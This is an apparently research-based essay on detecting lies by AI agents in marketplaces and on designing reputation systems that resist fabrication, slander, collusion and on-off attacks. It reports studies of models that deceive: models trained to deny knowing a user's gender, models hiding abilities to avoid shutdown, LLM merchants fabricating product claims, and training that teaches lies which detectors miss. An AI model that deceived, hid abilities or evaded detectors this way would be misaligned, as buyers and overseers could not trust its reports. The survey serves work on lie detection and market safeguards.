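Humans are poor at recognising lies from how people talk. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

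Researchers have tested language models on the same skill with games in which some players hold a secret role. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, ran 35 games of Mafia between ten copies of GPT-4o, two of which were mafia. They then asked GPT-4-Turbo to name the two from the transcripts. It got at least one right in 52% of its attempts, compared with 38% for random guesses. On transcripts of 28 human games, the figures were 59% and 40%.

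After the first day of play, when the judge model had little to go on except talk, it did no better than chance on the games played by models (31%). By the third day, after votes and deaths, its accuracy reached 69%. Kao and colleagues conclude that the models lied better than the people did. The comparison is shaky because the models wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six. Models stronger than both the players and the judge have since been released.

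The players may be even worse judges. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf, which has similar rules. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it had been deceptive, and the listeners recorded whether they thought so. Listeners who suspected deception were right 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% of all statements that speakers had labelled deceptive. The counts in the paper imply that listeners flagged about 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the others. In the report job, a flag from such a listener would raise the chance of fabrication from 10% to only 13%.

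These counts are rough. Some of the paper's totals conflict, and speakers probably counted caution as deceit, since even ordinary villagers labelled 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive. Listeners flagged only 40% of the statements that speakers called fabrications, compared with 51% of those that speakers called truthful. With only 28 fabrications, the difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the hope that outright lies sound more suspicious than true statements.

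The evidence for specific verbal cues to lying is no stronger. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), which studies model-written Werewolf dialogue in Chinese, takes candidate cues from earlier research and notes that this research does not validate them as measures of deception by language models. Even if a reliable cue existed, a liar that knew of it could rewrite its message to remove it.

### Judging by the content

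Judging what a message claims works much better than judging how it sounds. For Aletheia's Quest, EleutherAI used a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as the judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. It then listed the reply's factual claims and decided whether any were false or misleading. This method scored an AUROC of 0.926, and adding access to the suspect's internal workings raised it only to 0.945. Another team beat both scores on the last day.

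The contestants could test their methods repeatedly on the same data, which may have inflated their scores. The organisers' own judge had scored only 0.53 to 0.61 on the harder of the two datasets.

A more basic limitation is that the method counts confident mistakes as lies. EleutherAI's instructions told the judge to call a reply deceptive if it contained even one confidently stated falsehood. That suited a contest whose organisers had established what each model believed and counted statements against that belief as lies. In a market, honest sellers also make mistakes, so the method is a good check of a report's accuracy, but a failed check doesn't show that the seller lied.

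A liar could mislead by leaving things out or slanting its account without stating anything false, and EleutherAI thinks current tests largely fail to cover such cases. It could also lie about things the judge has no independent knowledge of. This is a serious gap for buyers, who often pay for a report because they don't know what it will say.

### How friendly talk weakens a judge

A seller can also try to influence the agent that judges it. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues paired two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3). In one set of tests, the copies exchanged three rounds of small talk on topics such as digital art. In others, the researchers supplied a scripted friendly conversation or told one copy that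 it had a long-standing relationship with the other.

They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-question survey about how dependable and predictable the partner seemed. The second was a set of investment games, in which an agent could hand over part of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. The partner would receive a multiple of the amount handed over and could choose how much to return. The third was a persuasion test, in which the partner argued against the agent's usual answer to a question and the researchers counted how often the agent changed it.

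On contentious yes-or-no questions, small talk raised the share of changed answers by an average of 16 to 18 percentage points, even though the wording of the argument did not change. In the $1,000 games, seven of the eight styles of small talk lowered investments, some slightly and some clearly. Across all 24 ways of building trust, investment and persuasion had weak negative correlations, from −0.04 to −0.26. Survey answers also tended to move in the opposite direction from investments, most strongly in the $1,000 games.

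An agent can therefore pass a trust test and still be easy to exploit. An operator might test its purchasing agent with an investment game, see that friendly talk doesn't make it hand over more money, and then let it start buying. The same talk could still make it easier for a seller to persuade the agent to excuse a faulty delivery.

The study's correlations compare ways of building trust, not individual agents, so they don't show that careful investors are more gullible than others. A changed answer may also be a better one, and all three models are now old. Still, the buyer can easily address the risk of gullibility by having a separate agent judge the delivery without seeing the conversation.

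### What only the operator can see

Whoever runs a model can often read the reasoning it writes before answering, which can reveal what the agent knew. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one of these models reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the answer and should deny knowing it, then told the user it had no information.

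A judge model that read the reasoning of these and similar trained liars reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest statements that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5, and the check in the report job scores 0.875. The judge's score is probably too high, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also did not tell the models to hide their intentions from the judge. A liar that knew of the judge could try to keep its plan out of its reasoning, and a dishonest operator could edit the reasoning before showing it to a buyer.

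An operator can also measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to separate the activations of lying models from those of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes, along with a method that involves asking the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and looking for a pattern in how strongly it leans towards each answer. The table gives median balanced accuracy for lies induced by a prompt and for lies the researchers trained into the model.

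| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the suspect statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Trained lies are probably closer to what a buyer would face from a seller whose agent lies by habit. Two of the methods performed at or near chance on them. Part of the drop in performance comes from the thresholds the detectors used to separate lies from truth. The first probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it could rank statements to some extent, but setting a suitable threshold would require known lies from the same kind of job.

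In the report job, the seller stays honest only if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 0.6. This gap equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so the detector needs a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8. At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the gap is only 0.3. Withholding payment whenever the detector flags a report would then not keep the seller honest, even if the buyer tested every report, and a deposit that relied on such a detector would have the same weakness.

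Other tests also show that good results often don't carry over to new settings. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers both prompted and trained lies, and Cooney and colleagues report that detectors of these kinds were near chance in many of its settings. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to recognise their own lies, which raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on new types. Each of the five probes that EleutherAI tested rated honest statements as more suspicious than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

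One reason may be that probes learn something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports near-perfect scores from the first fifth of a model's layers onwards, but warns that probes on the early layers may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Lies may also differ too much for one probe to detect them all. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception afterwards improved it by 0.108, but a buyer rarely knows in advance what type of lie to expect.

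Small errors in method can also change reported detection rates. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies while flagging only 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73%. Even at 73%, a positive reading in the report job would still mean an 89% chance of fabrication, but only if the 1% rate also holds for sellers' reports, which nobody has shown.

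The operator of a lying agent controls the model, its training and any readings the operator hands over. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* shows that training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest, but can also teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. Better options for an operator that wants an honest agent are further training on general anti-deception data and prompts that encourage honesty, which gave the best results in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). A buyer can only ask for honesty in its own message.

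### Whether dishonesty is a stable trait

How much a buyer should learn from a past lie depends on whether some agents have a deceptive character, a tendency to lie that they carry from one job to the next. Suppose that a seller's report has failed one check, with the usual 10% of reports fabricated. If one seller in ten always cheats and the others never do, there is a 64% chance that this seller's next report will be fabricated. If instead every seller fabricates one report in ten at random, the chance is 10%, even if the seller has confessed to fabricating the first report.

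A seller's lie in one setting predicts lies in another only if three conditions hold. The same model and instructions must still operate under the seller's name. The lie must have come from something lasting, such as the agent's training or its operator's standing orders, rather than from a single doctored input. And the agents that lie more than their peers in one setting must also do so in the other, which can be true even if every agent lies far more in one setting than in the other.

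The best evidence for a lasting tendency comes from models that researchers trained to have one. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to assume a user's gender did so, on average, in 60% to 78% of new tasks that involved gender only indirectly. Models trained to underperform at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. An operator could presumably train a seller's agent to cheat with similar consistency. But each of these models had only one secret, and the study's design depends on the gender models answering honestly about other matters, such as whether they know the user's age.

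Results from models without such training suggest that the setting matters more. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, every model lied in more than 76% of cases when the scenario gave it a reason to hide an ability, such as a chess program facing shutdown if its rating rose too high. When the scenario encouraged models to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, the rates stayed below about 32%. Average rates across settings ranged from 20% for Qwen3-235B to 42% for GPT-OSS-120B, but these averages don't show whether the same models lied most in each setting. Evidence against a fixed ranking comes from one family of models, whose larger versions lied less in some settings but more in another, where the rate of misleading explanations rose from 51% to 78%.

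An agent's dishonesty may be more consistent within one kind of lie than across different kinds. Detectors that Hopkins and colleagues trained on models denying that they could read pictures made of text characters also worked on models hiding their skill at chess. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role play. These results only hint at consistency in agents' behavior, because they concern how well lies can be detected rather than how often agents tell them.

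A direct test would put many agents through the same temptations and compare how they ranked for honesty in each. The benchmark in *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) would suit this test. It pairs a neutral version of each task with one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict of goals, and it uses explicit facts about the task to separate deception from lack of skill. Until someone publishes such rankings, a buyer should give most weight to lies that a seller told in similar work for a similar reward. A seller caught inventing a market study to get paid is a bad choice for the next market study, but there is little evidence yet on whether it would also lie about its delivery times.

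## How a record of past conduct becomes a reputation

A reputation is a summary of past conduct, attached to a name, that others use to decide how to deal with the name's holder. It helps them predict the holder's conduct and gives the holder a reason not to misbehave. The prediction can be useful even when the incentive fails, since buyers may learn to avoid a cheat that never changes its behaviour.

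### Turning a history into a number

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a formula for the chance that a seller's next delivery will be good:

score = (good outcomes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2).

A seller's score is the fraction of its deliveries that were good, calculated as if it had started with one good delivery and one bad one. A seller with no history therefore scores 1/2. After two good deliveries it scores 3/4, and a bad third delivery lowers that to 3/5. If the next five are good, it has seven good deliveries and one bad, and scores 8/10. Because of the bad delivery added at the start, a single good delivery can't earn a perfect score.

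The same score can rest on different amounts of evidence. Three good deliveries and no bad ones give 0.8, and so do 79 good and 19 bad. Under the model behind the formula, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.16 for the short record and 0.04 for the long one. A buyer therefore needs to know the number of deliveries as well as the score.

A seller's score also depends on what counts as a good outcome. In the report job, 95% of honest reports and 20% of fabricated ones pass the check. Over many checked deliveries, the score of a seller that is always honest therefore approaches 0.95, and the score of one that fabricates every report approaches 0.20. A seller whose score settles at 0.80 is probably fabricating about a fifth of its reports.

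The score becomes much less useful if unchecked deliveries count as good. Suppose that buyers check only 24% of deliveries. A seller that fabricates every report would then fail on only 19% of its deliveries and score about 0.81. A record should include only the deliveries that somebody checked. (These results, and the later ones for the report job, come from the example's invented figures.)

### Letting old evidence fade

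The formula works best when conduct doesn't change. ElSalamouny (2009) notes that the beta model assumes each party has a fixed chance of success. That is a poor assumption for an AI agent, whose operator can replace the underlying model at any time.

Jøsang and Ismail give older evidence less weight. Each time a new outcome arrives, they multiply the weight of all earlier ones by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome counts in full at first, but only about a third as much after ten more have arrived.

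Suppose a seller makes 25 good deliveries and then starts sending bad ones. Without fading, its score falls from 0.96 to 0.81 after five bad deliveries and reaches 0.5 after 25. With a fading factor of 0.9, the score falls from 0.91 to 0.56 after five bad deliveries and drops below 0.5 after seven.

Faster fading has two drawbacks. Good evidence fades too, so with a factor of 0.9 a perfectly honest seller can never score above 0.92. Bad evidence also fades sooner, which helps a seller that is waiting to cheat again as much as one that has reformed.

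### Good conduct on small jobs, fraud on a large one

A patient cheat can build up a good score and then use it to deceive someone. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

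Suppose a seller does 20 honest jobs, each a tenth of the size of the report job. It makes a total profit of 80 and reaches a score of 0.95. It then takes a job ten times the size of the report job, charges 1,000, and saves 600 by fabricating the work. If the score counts every job equally, the fraud lowers it only to 0.91.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. If the report job has a weight of 1, each small job has a weight of 0.1 and the large one a weight of 10. With these weights, the seller's score falls from 0.75 to 0.21 after the fraud.

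The drop to 0.21 protects later buyers but comes too late for the one who lost 1,000. Even by the unweighted score, that buyer faced about a 4.5% chance of a bad delivery, just above the 4% at which checking a job of this size is worth the cost.

### When the loss of future work deters a seller

The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the phrase "shadow of the future" for the effect of expected later dealings on present conduct. The report job can show how much future business a seller must expect for this effect to keep it honest. Suppose the buyer pays 100 in advance and can't get it back. It checks every delivery, the check has no false alarms, and the buyer never again hires a seller whose work fails the check.

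The seller gains an extra 60 by fabricating a report, but runs an 80% risk of losing all its future profit from this buyer. The expected loss exceeds the gain only if that profit is more than 75, because 80% of 75 is 60. Each honest job earns 40, so 75 is the profit from just under two more jobs.

If *p* is the chance that each job leads to another, the seller can expect *p* / (1 − *p*) more jobs. Cheating therefore fails to pay when

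0.8 × 40 × *p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ 60, or *p* ≥ 60 / 92 ≈ 65%.

This fits the general finding in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* that returning good for good succeeds when the same two parties are likely to meet again. The minimum *p* rises quickly under less favourable conditions. If the buyer checks only half of the deliveries, *p* must be at least 79%. If one job is ten times the usual size, the gain from fabricating it is 600, and the seller must expect about 19 more ordinary jobs. A seller that knows it is on its last job has no future profit to lose by fabricating it.

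False alarms also raise the threshold, because honesty no longer guarantees future work. At the usual rate of 5%, *p* must be at least 69%. An honest seller would also fail a check about once every 20 jobs and lose the buyer for good, so a workable reputation system has to tolerate some failures.

### When new buyers know the record

A seller that rarely meets the same buyer twice can still be deterred from cheating if new buyers know how it treated earlier ones. Biologists call cooperation on this basis indirect reciprocity, and they often study it with the donation game. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* describes this game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to give another player a larger benefit.

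Suppose that everyone helps a partner unless they know that the partner has a bad record. A player who helps others receives the benefit and pays the cost. One who never helps pays nothing, but receives the benefit only from partners who don't know about its past. If *k* is the chance of knowing a partner's record, the payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* imply that helping does better when

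benefit − cost > (1 − *k*) × benefit, or *k* > cost / benefit.

In the report job with payment in advance, the seller receives 100 for honest work that costs it 60, so honesty is more profitable than cheating only if more than 60% of buyers know the seller's record. Below that level, a cheat would earn more from the buyers who don't know its record than an honest seller earns from everyone.

The 60% figure is based on a cheat already having a bad record. In practice someone must first catch it, and it may keep fabricating for anyone who will still hire it. With an 80% detection rate, honesty pays only if the chance of a further offer is at least 60 / (12 + 80*k*), where *k* is the share of buyers who know the record. This minimum is the same 65% as before if every buyer knows the record, and 79% if 80% of them do. If only 60% know it, a further offer would have to be certain every time.

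The theory also requires a shared way of judging conduct. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, for how to treat someone with a given reputation, and an assessment rule, for how an action changes the reputation of the person who takes it. For example, agents need to agree on whether refusing to deal with a known cheat should count against the agent that refuses. If it does, agents will hesitate to refuse.

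Observers who assign reputations may also lack information. Nakamura and Masuda (2011), in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*, point out that earlier models often allowed for players who did not know a partner's reputation but overlooked observers who did not know it either. The simple threshold also depends on other agents reporting truthfully and on dishonest agents keeping the same name.

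### A marketplace that sees only complaints

In many markets, nobody checks most deliveries, and the platform learns about misconduct mainly from complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a market with language models as merchants, using products from the catalogues of 3,350 brands. Each merchant sees only part of a product's true record, then writes a listing to compete with its rivals. The study counts an added claim as a fabrication if the full record does not support it.

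Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were still 63–80% across the models even when merchants were told to list only genuine features. The study used two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The prompts put strong pressure on merchants to fabricate. One made beating competitors the merchant's only objective, and another ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model might apply to the request for honesty. The rates therefore measure fabrication when an operator asks for honesty but demands sales, and they probably overstate how often merchants would fabricate under milder instructions.

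Adding a warning to the request that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini, but the rates for Llama and Gemma stayed at 72% and 81%. Language models acting as buyers chose a listing with invented features over an honest one at least 80% of the time.

The simulated platform never learns which claims are true. It sees only a complaint rate, which mixes misled customers with satisfied ones who complain by mistake. The researchers' rule, called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), lowers a seller's reputation after each round by

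*s*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*).

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s* scales the penalty. The tolerance *τ* was about 0.075, so a seller lost reputation only if its complaint rate exceeded about 7.5%. The value of *λ* was about 3.6, which makes the penalty heavier for highly rated sellers. If *s* is 1 and 17.5% of customers complain, a seller with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.28, and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46. Reputations also recover a little each round.

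Yang and colleagues penalize trusted sellers more heavily because they assume that customers check those sellers' claims less closely. If fewer misled customers complain, more harm goes unreported for each complaint. If every seller faced the same penalty, a good reputation would protect a seller from the consequences of lying.

The researchers compared CARP with other rules in a five-round simulation with 30 merchants, which they repeated in 30 markets. An honest seller kept 100% of its sales under CARP, 96% under the beta formula, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without the tolerance. CARP also did best on a combined measure of harm to customers and losses to honest sellers, whichever of the four models played the merchants.

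### How far the penalty depends on its assumptions

CARP's perfect result for honest sellers is largely due to its design, because the researchers set the tolerance above the rate of mistaken complaints. A real platform would have to estimate that rate. Yang and colleagues suggest using the low end of the complaint rates across its sellers, which works if enough sellers are nearly honest.

Honest small sellers could also exceed the 7.5% limit by chance. If 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake, an honest seller with 20 sales in a round has about a 26% chance of receiving at least two complaints, which would put it over the limit. A platform could pool complaints over several rounds for such sellers, but it would then react more slowly to a cheat.

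The heavier weight on trusted sellers depends on an assumption the researchers did not test. A *λ* of 3.6 means that a misled customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest rating as about one with the highest. The platform can't measure this ratio from complaints because it never learns who was misled. The researchers leave the estimate to future audits. If misled customers complain about trusted sellers just as readily as about others, the rule punishes trusted sellers too harshly whenever they exceed the tolerance.

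A cheat could also try to stay just under the limit. When the researchers told merchants to do this, the merchants fabricated far too much and their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24–35% of customers. A seller that calculated perfectly how to stay under the limit would mislead fewer, about 2%, or about 13% if mistaken complaints became four times as common.

### Whether the penalty makes sellers more honest

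CARP protects customers partly by moving sales away from sellers with low ratings, and this can work even if no seller changes its behaviour. Yang and colleagues compared four conditions over six rounds to find out whether sellers would also become more honest.

In two of the four groups, merchants could lie without any effect on their reputation. One of these groups received no note, and the other received a bland note asking merchants to review how they wrote their listings. The third group faced the CARP penalty and received the same bland note. The fourth faced the penalty and received a more pointed note, called SPARC, whenever a merchant's reputation fell. Without mentioning honesty, this note said that something the merchant had changed in its last listing was hurting its sales, and told it to reverse the change.

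Merchants that received the penalty with the bland note fabricated about as often as those that could lie without penalty. When the penalty came with a SPARC note that stayed in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell by 57 (±3) and 62 (±4) percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 (±4) and 34 (±4) points for the two closed ones, compared with merchants that had the bland note and no penalty. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. When the note did not stay in memory, merchants started fabricating again once their reputations recovered.

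Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they held back from lying only when it lost them sales. The results with the bland note rule out the explanation that any extra prompt to reflect would have worked. But the experiment can't separate a reaction to the lost sales from obedience to the SPARC note, which directly orders the merchants to undo their last change. Adding a group that receives the SPARC note without losing reputation would help distinguish the two.

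The merchants' explanations are also an unreliable guide to their behavior, because knowing the incentive changed the explanations more than the behavior. Another group faced the penalty and had a standing reminder that unsupported claims lead to complaints and lost sales. In 27–69% of cases, depending on the model, these merchants wrote that they should withdraw a claim because it had hurt them. Their fabrication rate still stayed near 50%, compared with 6–31% with SPARC.

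The 65% threshold in the report job assumes that a seller works out how much it will lose by cheating. These merchants mostly didn't, even after losing sales. A platform can impose the penalty, but the seller's operator usually controls its agent's prompts and decides whether to add anything like SPARC. An operator that watches its sales has a reason to add it, unless it plans to cheat briefly and leave.

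### When agents can see each other's records

A record can also improve a group's results without making its members more truthful. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* studied a game in which 20 agents built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. In some runs, each agent saw a summary of how often its neighbours' announcements had matched their later actions.

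These records raised the share of the resource left at the end from 40% to 54% when agents had no permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they had permission. Across both versions, the proportion of runs that ended with the resource exhausted fell from 13% to zero. But the overall rate of false announcements hardly changed. Only promises of peace followed by attacks became less common, and these were already rare, at no more than about 2% of announcements.

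The agents may have used the records to decide whom to believe without worrying much about their own records. The amount of resource left is a poor measure of honesty, though, because it also rose when agents were allowed to lie. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, and the researchers had misled them about whether the resource could grow back.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect on behaviour with a system called RepuNet. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner and itself, and scored both from −1 to 1. It could pass its opinion on to others and decide whether to keep the partner for future rounds. The researchers tested 20 agents running GPT-4o mini in three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent could break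 its promise to share the proceeds. The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the effect came from the reputations that agents formed through their own dealings. Gossip added only two to four points, perhaps because agents met each other often enough to judge for themselves. In the energy-saving game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so it would have given little warning about cheats.

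In RepuNet, a bad reputation had a clear consequence because agents could drop a partner. In the resource game, the network was fixed, so a liar kept its neighbours. RepuNet also made agents assess their own standing, much like the SPARC note. Either difference could explain why behaviour changed in RepuNet but lying persisted in the resource game. Ren and colleagues removed self-assessment and partner assessment together, so their results don't show which one mattered.

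The RepuNet experiment also started with some agents instructed to put the group first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises this reliance on altruistic agents. In an open market, a buyer can't assume that any sellers have such instructions. Reputation may protect a group of cooperative agents from exploitation more easily than it creates cooperation among agents that all start out selfish.

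### Weighing the record against the work in hand

A good record justifies a little benefit of the doubt, but a buyer should still take a failed check seriously. In the report job, a seller with 20 good deliveries and no bad ones has about a 4.5% chance of sending a bad report. If its next report fails the check, the chance that the report was fabricated rises to about 43%, compared with 64% for an average seller in a market where 10% of reports are fabricated.

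*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to debates between AI agents. Several agents answer the same question, and a system combines their answers, often giving more weight to agents that have done well before. In an on-off attack, an agent answers honestly until it has a high weight, then submits wrong answers. For example, three dishonest agents can outvote seven that correctly find the centre of a circle if the three have built up more total weight.

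MiniRep weights each agent by its past record, then adjusts that weight according to the quality of the agent's current answer. To assess quality, it measures how well the answer agrees with the others, has a small language model judge whether the answer is correct, and checks for signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, since their agreement is weaker evidence.

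Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, up to three of them dishonest, on 100 tasks from each of three collections. On competition mathematics, MiniRep averaged 61.95% correct across seven kinds of attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative, which used the beta formula. With no attack, MiniRep scored 66.75% and a simple majority vote scored 59.25%, so some of MiniRep's advantage came from picking better answers in general.

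The evidence for resistance to on-off attacks is weaker. In eight programming tests in which attackers first built up a reputation, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five and tied in two. But it won by only one to three percentage points, or one to three answers out of 100. The researchers report no tests of statistical significance for these comparisons. Results on other tasks were mixed, and a simple majority vote did slightly better than MiniRep at programming when there were no attacks. The tests also left out the rounds in which agents would normally discuss and revise their answers.

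MiniRep can compare ten answers to the same question, which a buyer of a single report cannot do. The buyer could get some of the same protection by also ordering a small part of the work from a second seller, ideally one whose model tends to make different mistakes.

### Separate records for separate kinds of work

A single score can also hide what kind of work earned it. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose giving each agent a separate record, or "reputation card", for each type of task. In their example, a client needs a security audit of software that controls $10 million in assets. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate. Another has completed only 50, at 88%, but has also done 30 security audits, at 85%.

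The second agent is probably the better choice, even though an overall score would favour the first, because success at debugging doesn't show that an agent can find security flaws. The strength of the checks would matter even if the first agent had also passed ten security jobs, because in the example automated scanners checked those jobs, while human experts reviewed the second agent's audits. Chishti and colleagues would therefore give more weight to results from stricter checks, and would ask an agent with weak evidence for a larger deposit or turn it down. They have not tested this design in an experiment.

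Keeping a separate card for each type of work leaves less evidence on each card. A seller with 30 good deliveries and no bad ones scores 0.97 on a single record. If the deliveries are spread evenly over ten types of work, it has only three on each card and scores 0.80 on each. In a market with many narrow categories, experienced sellers would score almost the same as newcomers.

Narrow cards also let a dishonest seller cheat in one category and then move to another where its card is clean. Dishonesty may or may not carry over from one kind of work to another, so a sensible compromise is to keep ordinary failures on the card for that type of task and show a well-proven fabrication on all of the seller's cards. Buyers could then check the seller's first few jobs in a new category more often.

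## Whether other agents' reports can be believed

A record of past conduct is only as reliable as the reports in it. Most of what a buyer's agent can learn about an unfamiliar seller comes from other buyers' agents, which may lie, make mistakes, stay silent or collude.

Ignoring witnesses is also risky. *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems* (Jurca, 2007) describes an eleventh-century letter from Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo, to a partner in Alexandria who had neglected Khalluf's goods and left them unsold for years. Khalluf had heard warnings about the man but had gone into business with him anyway.

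### Four ways a record goes wrong

Slander is a false complaint, often about a rival. Jurca and Faltings, in *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism*, point out that a false complaint improves the accuser's standing relative to others. It can also reduce demand for a scarce seller that the accuser wants to keep using. In mutual praise, agents give each other unearned good reports, as the men with the fake painting did on eBay.

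A seller's record looks better than it should when buyers withhold bad reports more often than good ones. A buyer that depends on a seller may withhold a complaint to avoid worse service or a bad report in return. Even a buyer that faces no such risk has little reason to report, because its report mainly helps its competitors.

Honest witnesses can also misjudge a delivery. *OSReward* (2026) tests AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. Most were too lenient. Their most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task as a success, and they relied far more on the agent's own account than on screenshots of what it had done.

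The table shows the beta formula applied to sellers in the report job, each with 20 checked deliveries. These results and the later ones for the report job are calculated from invented figures.

| Failure | Seller | Accurate record | Distorted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slander: five false complaints | Always honest | 19 good, 1 bad: 0.91 | 19 good, 6 bad: 0.74 |
| Mutual praise: 20 invented good reports | Always fabricates | 4 good, 16 bad: 0.23 | 24 good, 16 bad: 0.60 |
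| Silence: buyers report one failure in four | Always fabricates | 4 good, 16 bad: 0.23 | 4 good, 4 bad: 0.50 |
| Misjudgement: checks miss 60% of fabrications, not 20% | Always fabricates | 4 good, 16 bad: 0.23 | 12 good, 8 bad: 0.59 |

Collecting more reports doesn't correct silence or leniency. The last two scores would still be about 0.50 and 0.60 after 2,000 deliveries instead of 20. Leniency does less harm if every witness is equally lenient, since honest sellers still score higher than dishonest ones. Witnesses who slander or praise can change the ranking, because they choose whom to target.

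### Discounting unreliable witnesses

One remedy is to give a witness's reports less weight if its earlier reports were unreliable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, borrow a rule for this from ad hoc networks, in which devices pass on each other's messages without central control. Each agent keeps three scores for every peer, all calculated much like the beta score. One covers the peer's work as the agent itself has judged it, another covers the peer's reliability as a witness, and the third is the peer's overall reputation. The rule has four steps:

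1. The agent judges a seller's delivery and adds the result to its first-hand record and to the seller's overall reputation. Older results fade.
2. It asks a few other agents for their first-hand records of the seller.
3. It tests how far each witness's score for the seller departs from the seller's current reputation. If the gap is too large, it counts the report against the witness.
4. It accepts a report that passes this test or comes from a witness it already trusts, and adds a fraction of that witness's counts to the seller's reputation.

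The test in step 3 calculates

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two scores and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their variances, which shrink as evidence accumulates. A report fails if the result reaches a set tolerance. (The paper appears to print the condition for a trusted witness the wrong way round, because a high value there means many rejected reports.)

Suppose a buyer has had eight good deliveries and two bad ones from a seller, which gives a score of 0.75. The tolerance is 2, the fraction in step 4 is one fifth, and there is no fading. Witness A reports 16 good deliveries and 4 bad ones, a score of 0.77. The test gives 0.15, so the buyer accepts the report, and the seller's score rises to 0.76. Witness B, a slanderer, reports 20 bad deliveries and no good ones, a score of 0.05. The test gives 5.5, so the buyer rejects the report. If the buyer had pooled all three records,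 the seller's score would have fallen to 0.48.

A more careful slanderer would pass the test. If B claimed ten good deliveries and ten bad ones, the test would give 1.6 and the buyer would accept the report. One such report would lower the seller's score only from 0.76 to 0.70, but ten, perhaps from one party using many names, would lower it to 0.57.

The test gives the least protection to the buyers that need it most, those with no experience of the seller. Such a buyer starts from a score of 0.5, which is so uncertain that even B's 20 invented failures give a result of only 1.6, and the buyer would accept them.

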